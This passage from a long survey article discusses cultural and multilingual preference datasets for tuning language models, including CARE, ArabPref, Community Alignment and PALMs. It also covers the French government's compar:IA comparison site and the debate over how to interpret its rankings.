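Every average rose, but some gains are too small to mean much with 150 questions. Guo and colleagues argue that preference tuning helps models that already know something about a culture and does little for the others. Mistral's results fit this claim, but Llama's don't, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and then made the largest gain in the table.

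Using GPT-4o as the judge might also inflate the gains. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers that the raters scored, and if they often preferred its answers, the training would have taught the small models to write more like GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's scores closely matched those of native speakers in a reliability check (a correlation of 0.93).

Knowledge of a culture seems to matter more than preference tuning. A version of Llama with extra pretraining and instruction training in Japanese scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, compared with 2.63 for the original. Tuning that version on CARE raised the score only to 6.01. Prompting can sometimes work as well as tuning. When told to answer as a native Chinese person, the untuned Qwen model scored 7.94 in Chinese, compared with 7.61 after DPO. But a similar prompt lowered Gemma's score in Arabic from 5.33 to 4.07, so the method is unreliable.

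### Native or translated preferences?

Guo and colleagues also tuned the four models on three general preference datasets. UltraFeedback and OpenOrca were machine-translated from English and contain no human judgments. GPT-4 ranked the answers in UltraFeedback, while in OpenOrca, GPT-4's answers are assumed to be better than Llama's. HelpSteer3 contains native prompts and human judgments but isn't specifically about culture. The table shows the average change in score across the four models.

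| Training data | Type | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Native judgments, cultural | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| UltraFeedback | Translated, general | +0.34 | +0.08 | – |
| OpenOrca | Translated, general | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| HelpSteer3 | Native, general | – | −0.25 | −0.04 |

CARE did best in all three languages, but this doesn't prove that native judgments were the reason. If they were, HelpSteer3 should have done well too, yet in Chinese it did worse than both translated datasets. CARE more likely did best because its questions resemble the test questions. In Arabic, UltraFeedback produced three-quarters of CARE's average gain, and with Llama it did very slightly better than CARE. This fits the earlier finding that general-purpose reward models work across languages.

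The CARE paper emphasises that its dataset succeeded with 3 to 17 times fewer examples than general preference data. This is true when CARE is compared with the translated datasets in Arabic and Japanese. In Chinese the difference was small, with 1,513 training questions in CARE and 1,700 to 2,000 pairs in the translated datasets. HelpSteer3 was smaller than CARE, which may be one reason it did badly.

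Researchers would have to keep the questions and answers the same and change only the raters to isolate the value of native judgments. Chinese speakers could rate the answers in Chinese, while Americans rated English translations. Comparing models tuned on each set of ratings would show how much the raters mattered. It would also help to separate factual questions from those that depend on taste, because an American with a search engine could probably judge the factual ones well.

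Models also generally did worse when the researchers translated CARE's questions into English, especially on questions originally in Chinese and questions about proverbs and slang. Translation damages questions like these because a proverb often depends on its wording. The gap was smaller for questions about everyday life. For social norms and everyday customs, web searches even returned better answers in English than in the local language. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because local people rarely write down what everyone around them knows, while foreigners ask about it online.

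### One written language, 22 countries

CARE treats Arab culture as a single category, with two main raters. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) divides it by country. Its dataset, ArabPref, covers the 22 Arab League members in English and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language these countries share. For each country, it contrasts an accepted behavior with a discouraged one.

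ArabPref's preferred answers differ widely by country. On alcohol, they range from a strict ban in Saudi Arabia and Libya, through drinking only in certain venues in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, to fairly relaxed norms in Lebanon. Couples can hold hands in Lebanon and urban Tunisia, but the preferred answers for Egypt and Syria advise against it. Each example specifies a country, so a model doesn't have to blend these norms into one majority view. A user who writes in standard Arabic without mentioning a country would still get some default, perhaps the Egyptian one, since Egypt is the place mentioned most in the cultural part of Arabic web text.

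These are preferences in a different sense from CARE's. Liang and colleagues began with travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions, all in English. They used Google's Gemini to turn these into pairs of behaviours, then translated the pairs into Arabic. Travel advice on how to avoid giving offence in Muscat may have little to do with what an Omani wants from a chatbot.

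Forty native speakers, nearly all living in the countries concerned, checked the test material and rejected about 15% of the English examples. Nobody checked the 31,060 training pairs this way, so a similar proportion may be wrong.

In the multiple-choice test, the correct answer is the behaviour that is appropriate in a particular Arab country, and the wrong options include customs from other Arab countries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B and for Jais, a 7-billion-parameter model adapted for Arabic, both tuned with DPO.

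| Training data | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 39.4 |
| ArabPref | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 | 40.2 |
| CARE, Arabic part | 67.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 45.6 |
| Both | 68.6 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 43.1 |

The Arabic part of CARE has fewer than 900 questions and two main raters, yet on ArabPref's own test, training on it worked about as well as training on ArabPref for Qwen and much better for Jais in Arabic. A small set of native judgments can therefore compete with a far larger set of machine-written pairs, even when those pairs specify the country. On open-ended questions in Arabic, ArabPref did clearly better than CARE for Jais and Llama, and slightly worse for Qwen. But ArabPref had an advantage on these questions, because Gemini helped write both the training and the test examples, and GPT-4o may have given higher scores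 to answers in a similar style.

Larger models did better without any special training. GPT-5.4 answered 79.2% of the questions correctly in English and 75.9% in Arabic. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, the best model tested, reached 80.5% and 76.5%.

Every model in the multiple-choice comparison did better in English than in Arabic, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues usually found. The most likely reason is the direction of translation. Most of CARE's questions were first written in the local language, while ArabPref's were first written in English, and models tended to do better in the original language. The subject may also matter, because ArabPref is mostly about etiquette, which foreigners discuss at length in English.

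The training data showed a similar pattern. On open-ended questions in Arabic, all three small models scored slightly higher after training on only the English pairs than after training on only the Arabic ones. As with Hong and colleagues' translated comparisons, this result is weak evidence about native data, because Arabic speakers didn't write ArabPref's Arabic examples.

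## Community Alignment: preferences collected in five countries and five languages

CARE's raters judged answers in their own languages, but they could choose only from answers written by nine models. Every collection of preference comparisons has this limit, however carefully the developer recruits the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by researchers at Meta, describes experiments that measured how much the limit matters and a subsequent dataset, Community Alignment, designed to work around it. Its raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and they chose between answers in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi.

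### When nobody offers the answer people want

In Zhang and colleagues' example, someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would like a secular reply about healing taking time. If a developer generates four replies, all secular, and asks people from both groups to choose, a religious rater will pick the kindest or the best written, and her choice will look just like a secular rater's. Hiring more religious raters wouldn't help, because they would be choosing from the same four replies.

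*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for serving people with different values, cites Community Alignment for the same point. Pollsters have known for decades that the options on a questionnaire affect its results, but Zhang and colleagues argue that people who collect preference data have largely overlooked this.

How much it matters depends on two things: how widely people's preferences vary, and how similar models' answers are.

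### What 15,000 people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American one also matched on race. The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, a wedding toast or help with a blog headline, and each person saw 20 of them.

Zhang and colleagues needed answers that differed in values and not just in wording. For 70% of the prompts, they used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey:

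- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason, individual autonomy and social change.
- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour individual autonomy, tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

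In everyday answers, these values appear in a much milder form. When someone asks for ideas for redecorating a living room, the self-expression answer emphasises personal style, and the survival answer emphasises practical, durable furniture. For an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, the secular-rational answer praises the democratisation of information, and the traditional one praises collaboration. The labels are quite loose, because someone may choose the answer about durable furniture for a practical reason, such as having small children, rather than because of their values.

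Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model wrote several answers to each prompt. The researchers picked three, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them, and added a fourth that Llama had written with no instructions about values. Professionals translated nearly all the prompts and answers into the other languages, leaving out a few that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In India, half the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English.

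A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's score on each dimension was the average across their choices. In every country most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

Results were similar across the five countries, with nearly all the variation within countries, although these dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the survey's questions are about God, abortion and national pride, while their prompts were about everyday tasks. A devout person in Brazil and an atheist in France may want the same advice on public speaking. The study's design probably also made countries look more alike, because everyone chose from translations of the same English answers and the translators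 had dropped prompts that didn't work well in other languages.

Some of the variation between individuals is likely to be noise. The main analysis excluded every choice of Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts would concern the two dimensions, and between five and six of those choices would remain, or fewer than three per dimension. Someone who picked three times at random from the labelled answers would get a perfectly balanced score only about a quarter of the time, so people with no leaning would look quite varied.

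### How 21 models compared

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models, including outdated versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model answered every prompt 20 times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end of a dimension than the survey's balanced answer, and the researchers averaged each model's scores for each round.

In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched only 41% of people's preference scores, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did on at least one dimension.

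People often chose Llama's ordinary answer, so the 59% figure is not the share of people who disliked the models' answers. The ordinary answer was one of four options, so random choice would have selected it 25% of the time, but people chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as one of the labelled answers, which gave one side two options out of four. That is a fair reason, but excluding them removes the evidence that many people were happy with what a model normally writes. When the researchers put those choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many in each country stayed on the survival side.

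Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Each model's score averages many more answers than a person's, so the models would look more uniform even if their answers varied as much as people's choices. The models could also write at length, while the balanced answer was two or three sentences long. A long answer about Wikipedia has more room to mention inclusivity, which might lead GPT-4o to class it as self-expression. Neither is likely to explain why nearly all the models were on the same side. In later tests on OpenAssistant prompts, Davey and colleagues also found that answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people.

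The pattern was weaker outside English. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models still leaned mainly towards secular-rational and self-expression values, but their scores were more spread out. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement, accessibility and inclusivity when asked in English for the introduction about Wikipedia. When asked in Hindi, it emphasized that Wikipedia costs nothing, saves time and checks its information for neutrality and accuracy.

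A developer collecting comparisons in Hindi may therefore start with a different range of candidate responses from one working in English, even with the same model and prompts. If raters in the two languages then choose differently, the candidates could be the reason. GPT-4o's labelling errors probably don't explain the shift in Hindi, since it labelled the survey's Hindi answers about as accurately as the English ones. It was right 80% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88% on the survival dimension.

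### Asking for four different answers at once

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by sending the same prompt to a model four times. The model generates each response partly at random, without access to the others, so if one kind of answer is rare, most sets of four will not include it. For example, if a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, whatever the prompt, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take more than 20 answers per prompt, far more than anyone would want to read before choosing.

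Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes a second answer of that kind less likely. They gave the model a single prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the answers in order, and each one depends on those before it. Because the prompt asks for variety, an answer that recommends taking a break makes the next one more likely to recommend getting on with the work. A program then splits the text into four answers and shows them to the rater.

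The researchers tried this with the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four independent answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and three of them asked "What's on your mind?" When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. The request did not mention the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, but answers written together covered them better than independent answers did. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The table shows the equivalent numbers for 1,000 prompts.

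| Sets of four answers | Ordinary sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At least one traditional answer | 150 | 600 |
| No traditional answer | 850 | 400 |
| At least one survival answer | 300 | 530 |
| No survival answer | 700 | 470 |

A rater who prefers traditional answers could choose one for 450 more prompts, and a rater who prefers survival answers could choose one for 230 more.

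Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues write that 60% to 80% of ordinary sets lack these values. That range fits the 70% figure for survival answers and the 77.5% average for the two values, but it understates the shortage of traditional answers, at 85%.

With the new method, 400 prompts in 1,000 still have no traditional answer. Some, such as the survey's "Who were the Normans?", probably don't call for one. But the method also depends on which values the model offers as alternatives. Asked about the cousin who wants to borrow money, Llama might suggest refusing politely, lending a little, giving the money as a gift, and drawing up a written agreement. A rater in Lucknow who would take the question to the oldest uncle still wouldn't find that answer among the choices.

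### Can models learn values from these sets?

To see how the candidate replies affect training, Zhang and colleagues made three versions of a dataset from 5,463 opening prompts in PRISM. The first had four answers that Llama 3.3 wrote independently, and the second kept PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models and had been rated by its participants. The third had four answers that Llama 3.3 wrote together.

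GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers. It acted as a rater with one fixed value, for instance always choosing the most traditional answer in the set, and broke ties at random. It did this for each of the four values. The researchers used the results to adapt two Llama models in four ways: ten examples in the prompt, SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Dobler and colleagues used on logic puzzles. GPT-4o then compared the adapted models' answers to 608 other prompts with the original models' answers. The table shows the win rates for DPO in percent, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 70-billion-parameter model.

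| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's replies, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| Traditional | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |
| Survival | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |

With ordinary sampling, most win rates were close to 50%. Taking answers from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for varied answers. When the answers in a set express the same values, GPT-4o's choice between them is close to random and provides almost no training signal.

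With the new sampling, the three methods that change the model mostly reached win rates between 70% and 90%, and 17 of the 24 combinations of value, method and model reached at least 70%. Five of the other seven were for secular-rational values, perhaps because the original models already expressed those values and had less room for improvement. Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable. For survival values, the smaller model's win rate was 42.8% with examples from the new sampling, down from 49.4% with examples from PRISM's own replies.

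GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of values. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues point out that their negative result doesn't depend on its accuracy, because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and marked the results, and the models still mostly failed to learn its preferences from ordinary sets.

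Their positive result is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge. They tested only two dimensions of preference and would have liked to show that the new sampling helps with many others. GPT-4o also chose far more consistently than any real rater would. A person who usually likes traditional answers will sometimes choose a secular one because it is clearer or funnier, so training on human choices would probably change a model less. The experiment shows that varied candidates make it possible to learn a preference, but not how well a model would learn the preferences of actual people in Italy or India.

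### Who made the choices in the dataset

Community Alignment supplies the human choices that the training experiment lacked. Its raters worked in two rounds, in April and May and in September and October 2025. The first release had about 192,000 comparisons from 3,196 people, and the version that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR machine learning conference has 233,319 from 3,603. In the first release, 63% of the comparisons were in languages other than English, including a substantial amount in Hindi, which is almost absent from OpenAssistant's mostly English and Spanish data.

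Raters started with prepared prompts, then wrote their own. As in PRISM, they were asked to talk about something important to them, such as work, religion or family. Llama 3.3 generated all the candidate responses, four for each message. For the first message, it generated three together and one separately, in the usual way. For later messages, it generated all four together. The team told raters to go by their own opinion, not by what the company might want, whereas OpenAssistant's rankers had to follow shared guidelines.

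Raters mark only their favourite of four answers, so the order of the other three is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out. Each choice therefore gives three training pairs instead of the six a full ranking would give, and the choices together give about 700,000 pairs. Raters also explained their choices in 28% of the conversations.

At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Most preference datasets have only one judgment per item, but with these a developer can see when people are closely divided over a reply, such as one about a family dispute. The records also show which choices came from the same person, so the developer can check whether the same people repeatedly disagree with each other, which can't be checked with anonymous pairs.

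The national samples of 15,000 people took part only in the survey. The dataset's raters came from a data-labelling company that paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The team tried to make the raters resemble the people who use generative AI in each country, with mixed success.

| Country | Raters | Men | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over | Some or complete graduate study |
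|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 51% | 8% | 22% |
| France | 505 | 50% | 45% | 8% | 50% |
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 74% | 4% | 29% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 48% | 9% | 45% |
| United States | 672 | 55% | 42% | 12% | 42% |

People over 55 struggled with the rating software, and some needed help by video call. To correct part of the imbalance, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity come close to the target in each country. They could not balance education as well, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

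Every rater also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and raters had to explain their choices in English so the company could check them. A Hindi speaker who knows no English could not take part, although she is among the people a Hindi chatbot would help most. The data is native in the sense that raters judged answers in a language they spoke well, but it leaves out many people who use only that language.

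Language and country also vary together. Everyone who rated French answers lives in France, and everyone who rated Portuguese answers lives in Brazil. If French raters prefer shorter answers than Brazilians do, the reason could be French taste, the French language or the way Llama writes French. India is the only country with raters in two languages, but the team assigned each person there to Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. Those who rated in English may well differ from those who rated in Hindi in schooling, region and income. About a quarter of the Indian raters belong to Dravidian groups, whose languages include Tamil and Telugu. The dataset has no text in those languages, so these raters' choices appear under Hindi or English.

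Answers that vary in values don't necessarily vary in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used Community Alignment to test whether people reward chatbots for agreeing with them. In the English data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 15.7%, which suggests that raters had no general preference for agreement. But in the remaining 67.8% of pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable, so those pairs can't show whether raters would have chosen a more agreeable answer.

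### Translating the answers back into English

Some studies using Community Alignment have excluded its non-English data or translated it into English. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used only the English comparisons and, to reduce computation, included only 200 of the people who had made at least 50 of them. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used data from all five countries but translated the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian material into English with Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model.

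PALMs are five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on the choices of raters in one country. The training data ranges from about 92,000 pairs for France to 193,000 for India. For each choice, Qwen used five psychological theories of personality, values and morality to explain why someone of the rater's age, gender, education and political leaning might have preferred that answer. The models learned from the choices with these explanations as background, and write a similar explanation before answering. Dey and colleagues describe the explanations as plausible rather than true. Many raters had given reasons in their own words, but Dey and colleagues did not build the method on them.

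The researchers tested each model on a personality questionnaire, questions about cultural norms, and opinion questions about values and morality. They then compared the answers with data from the same country. The table shows the average score, where 1 is the best possible.

| Country | Llama before training | SFT and DPO on Community Alignment | PALMs, with explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
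| United States | 0.522 | 0.683 | 0.726 | 0.642 |
| India | 0.490 | 0.653 | 0.738 | 0.646 |
| Brazil | 0.468 | 0.588 | 0.618 | 0.592 |
| France | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| Italy | 0.487 | 0.590 | 0.703 | 0.643 |

Training Llama only on people's choices between everyday chatbot answers raised its score in every country, so those choices evidently helped it predict people's survey answers too. In Brazil, France and Italy, however, Llama trained this way did not outscore Gemini, a stronger model with no such training. PALMs outscore Gemini in those three countries only with the invented explanations.

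It is less clear how much of the improvement is specific to each country. All five models improved by a similar amount, and some of the gain could come from learning to answer as an ordinary person instead of as a polite assistant. If the model trained on Indian choices predicted French opinions as well as the model trained on French choices did, the country would not have mattered much. The table can't rule this out, because it compares each model only with opinions from its own country.

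Dey and colleagues reasonably translated the data into English so that differences between languages would not obscure differences between populations. They acknowledge that a person's own language may carry cultural meaning that the models miss. For example, a Brazilian may have chosen an answer because its Portuguese sounded warm. If that warmth is lost in the English translation, her choice would look arbitrary. PALMs therefore learn only the Brazilian preferences that survive a small model's translation, and a developer could not use the results to decide how a chatbot should write in Portuguese.

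Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, argue that Community Alignment and PRISM mainly record which assistant answers people like, not the cultural values behind those preferences. They instead started with interviews from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 invented dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected response. All of the text is in English.

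The survey answers differ by country. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from, and it was right 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the invented dilemmas, compared with 20% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between countries, but they scored people on only two dimensions and asked about everyday tasks. Both results can be true. A model trained on PLURAL may give an Indian user a more typically Indian view of obedience in children, but it won't necessarily give her redecorating advice she likes better.

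## compar:IA: a public chatbot comparison site for French speakers

Community Alignment paid its raters, whereas blind comparison sites collect preferences from anyone who visits. A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which makes it harder to vote for a favourite brand. Developers can use these preference votes to rank or train models.

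The best known of these sites began as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors write the prompts and judge the answers, so the languages in its data depend on who hears about the site. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a widely used dataset from the same team, contains a million conversations, of which only about 15,000 (1.5%) are in French. French is also rare among more recent votes. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* ranking for French prompts was based on 52,096 votes. Two months earlier, LMArena had 689,199 votes from conversations with more than one exchange, so French probably supplied less than 8% of all its votes. Speakers of other languages have this problem too. Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, introduced a comparison site for India because existing rankings focus on English and Western subjects.

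The French government opened its own site, compar:IA, in October 2024. The Ministry of Culture runs it with the state's digital directorate, and the first version reused Chatbot Arena's code. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) reports that by February 7, 2026, visitors had written over 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes. Of the roughly 401,000 entries in the team's language count, 89% were in French and 8.6% in English. That is more than 20 times as much French as in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

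Visitors can vote on a whole conversation or react to a single message, and the vote total seems to combine the two. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* lists about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions.

### From a question to an open dataset

Visitors need no account and receive no payment. They tick a box agreeing that others may reuse their conversations, then write a prompt or choose one the site suggests. Suggested prompts account for fewer than 6% of queries. Two unnamed models answer, and the visitor can continue the conversation, react to individual messages or vote. The site then names the models and estimates how much electricity they used. In February 2026 it offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

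In *Which AI is the most expert?*, Erkeletyan describes one such comparison. The prompt, one of the site's suggestions, asked for arguments for banning AI on social and environmental grounds. One answer opened by noting that the subject was controversial and ended with counter-arguments the prompt hadn't requested. The other gave only the case for a ban but included stray notes from the model's reasoning. Erkeletyan tried to guess the models and ruled out ChatGPT because neither answer began with a compliment or used emojis. The balanced answer came from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and the blunter one from GLM 4.7, a model with 357 billion parameters from the Chinese company Zhipu. A vote for Gemma could mean that the voter likes balance, prefers polished prose or was put off by the stray notes.

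Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the team removes the whole conversation and its votes instead of blanking out names. This excludes about 5% of conversations, which aren't a random sample. A question about whether to lend money to a cousin that includes his name and debts is more likely to be removed than a question about the capital of Peru. The team keeps toxic material so that researchers can study it (compar:IA, 2026).

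The French Ministry of Culture now publishes the data as a single dataset, with over 675,000 pairs of responses and about 208,000 preferences. The dataset carries the French state's standard open licence, Etalab 2.0, but developers may use answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, only for analysis and evaluation. Companies can therefore train models on only some of the comparisons.

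### How votes become a ranking

compar:IA ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies most reward models and gives each model a score that takes its opponents into account. As the site's *From votes to a leaderboard* explains, if models were ranked simply by the share of contests they won, a model that had won its only three contests would score 100%, and beating a weak model would count as much as beating a strong one. France's expert centre for regulating digital platforms helped develop the ranking, which covers all votes and reactions since October 2024.

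The ranking of June 16, 2026 includes 112 models, and those near the top have similar scores. The first has 1,153 points and the 18th has 1,103. On the scale that chatbot rankings usually use, a 50-point gap means people would prefer the first model to the 18th in about 57% of comparisons. Models from the French company Mistral are second and third, but given the margin of error, the second-place model could rank anywhere from first to ninth.

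Pooling all votes since 2024 also assumes that the site's visitors have stayed much the same. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for learning digital skills. Students may have supplied many of the votes for models added that year, but few of the votes for models the site had already withdrawn. The formula can compare an old model with a new one through shared opponents, but only if both groups of voters judge in similar ways.

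### The dispute over Mistral's first place

When the government site compar:IA published its first ranking in November 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, came first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash came next, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek v3. The French AI school aivancity published an article advising readers to treat the result with caution. It argued that voters don't check facts and may reward a warm or familiar style, and that models trained on a lot of French text, such as Mistral's, have a clear advantage. The school has an interest in the matter, because the same article promotes its own rankings as less biased.

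The operators accept much of the criticism. They state that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not factual accuracy, and that it is not an official recommendation or a measure of technical performance.

If Mistral's French is more natural, though, someone who wants a chatbot for use in French has a sound reason to choose it, and it would be odd to call that a bias. A French background also doesn't guarantee a high rank. In June 2026, three older Mistral models ranked 104th, 107th and 108th, and two models from jpacifico, the developer of the French-tuned Chocolatine models, ranked 109th and 111th. Some of the votes behind jpacifico's rankings may have been unfair, because Chocolatine needed its own instructions to perform comparably, and early visitors may have seen it without them.

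Larger and newer models don't always rank higher either. Gemma 3 12B, the small model in Erkeletyan's comparison, ranked 34th, while GLM 4.7, about 30 times its size, ranked 65th. Gemma was also roughly level with a DeepSeek model that came out 13 months later and has over 100 times as many parameters. Perhaps most visitors ask questions that a small model can answer well, or perhaps they like the way Gemma writes.

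### Do other French speakers agree?

LMArena's French-only ranking of December 21, 2025 came out about a month after compar:IA's first ranking. The table shows the position of each company's highest-ranked model.

| Company | compar:IA, November 2025 | LMArena, French only, December 2025 | compar:IA, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1st | 5th | 2nd |
| Alibaba | 4th | 7th | 7th |
| DeepSeek | 5th | 15th | 16th |

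Mistral ranks lower on LMArena, but its fifth place there is based on 732 votes, with a margin of error from first to 40th. The ranges for Alibaba and DeepSeek are even wider. These rankings are consistent with French speakers on the two sites having identical tastes or quite different ones.

The contrast is sharper with LMArena's votes in all languages. On October 16, 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place in LMArena's ranking for conversations with more than one exchange. A month later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was outside compar:IA's top ten, and by June 2026 it was 29th there. But the version on LMArena reasoned at length before answering, and compar:IA may have offered a different one.

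### Why a different ranking need not mean a different culture

Even if both sites had offered the same version of Claude, the gap may have arisen because their visitors asked about different things, as with PRISM's regional rankings, and not because French people want something different from a chatbot. Two sites can rank models differently even when their visitors have the same tastes. For example, 65% of visitors to each site might prefer model A to model B for homework, and 40% might prefer it for programming. If homework makes up 80% of the questions on one site and programming the rest, A wins 60% of the comparisons there. If homework makes up only 30% on the other site and programming the rest, A wins 47.5% and ranks below B.

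Science and education account for 32% of the topic labels on compar:IA, which Termignon and colleagues suspect is due to heavy use in schools and universities. The Académie de Paris, the city's education authority, presents the site to teachers as a way to show pupils the strengths and limits of chatbots. More than 1,400 people have signed up for materials to run workshops using the site. A class of 15-year-olds comparing two explanations of photosynthesis may well choose differently from an engineer checking code, whichever country they live in.

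The site's presentation may also encourage questions about French language and culture, which could favor a French model. Visitors probably ask few questions about work, because they know the site may publish what they write. Some may type short questions just to test the models, and so never find out which is more useful for a long task.

Termignon and colleagues warn that visitors may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and that some may vote without reading both. A model may also lose votes if it responds slowly. The same model can behave differently on two sites. Some hosting companies run compressed versions without disclosing it, and compar:IA at first gave open models no background instructions, while proprietary ones typically came with their own.

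Finally, visitors choose to take part, and they are probably more interested in AI than most people. compar:IA doesn't record their age, occupation or location, so nobody can tell whether Mistral's support comes mainly from teenagers, civil servants or software developers.

### Separating taste from everything else

The published data would allow a first check, because they include topics, response times and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in each answer. Researchers could see whether Mistral keeps its place when they compare answers of similar length on the same topics. Leaving out conversations about science and education would give a rough idea of how much schools affect the ranking, but no reanalysis can recover the voters' backgrounds.

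Finding out whether culture matters would take a new experiment. A team could collect real questions from French and English speakers, translate each into the other language, and have the same ten models answer every question in both. People in France, Quebec and Senegal would judge the French answers, and people in Britain and the United States would judge the English ones. All the judges would follow the same instructions and complete a survey about their age, work and use of AI.

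If people in France and Quebec ranked the same French answers differently, the models' French could not fully explain the difference. Bilingual Canadians could judge both the French and English answers, which would change the language but keep the same raters. Some raters could judge versions edited to the same length and format, to show how much style matters. Some of compar:IA's own visitors could also take part, to show how far their choices differ from those of people recruited to match the population.

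Collecting profiles on a large scale is feasible. Prolific's *HUMAINE* had more than 20,000 participants, sampled by demographic group, compare 27 models. Its 21,352 judgments amount to about one per person, so they can be used to compare groups but not to check whether individuals choose consistently.

### Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian

compar:IA is expanding first to Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The team began adapting the interface in November 2025, and hopes to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. In the count of February 2026, Danish had 1,240 prompts. Swedish and Lithuanian were not among the ten most common languages, so each had at most 234, the number for Portuguese in tenth place. Even Latin had 259.

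Denmark's digital agency supports the Danish version, AI-arenaen, which offers 35 models, according to DataEthics.eu. Visitors can compare two randomly chosen models or pick the pair themselves. Researchers would need to analyse the self-chosen pairs separately, because people who pick a model may already have an opinion of it.

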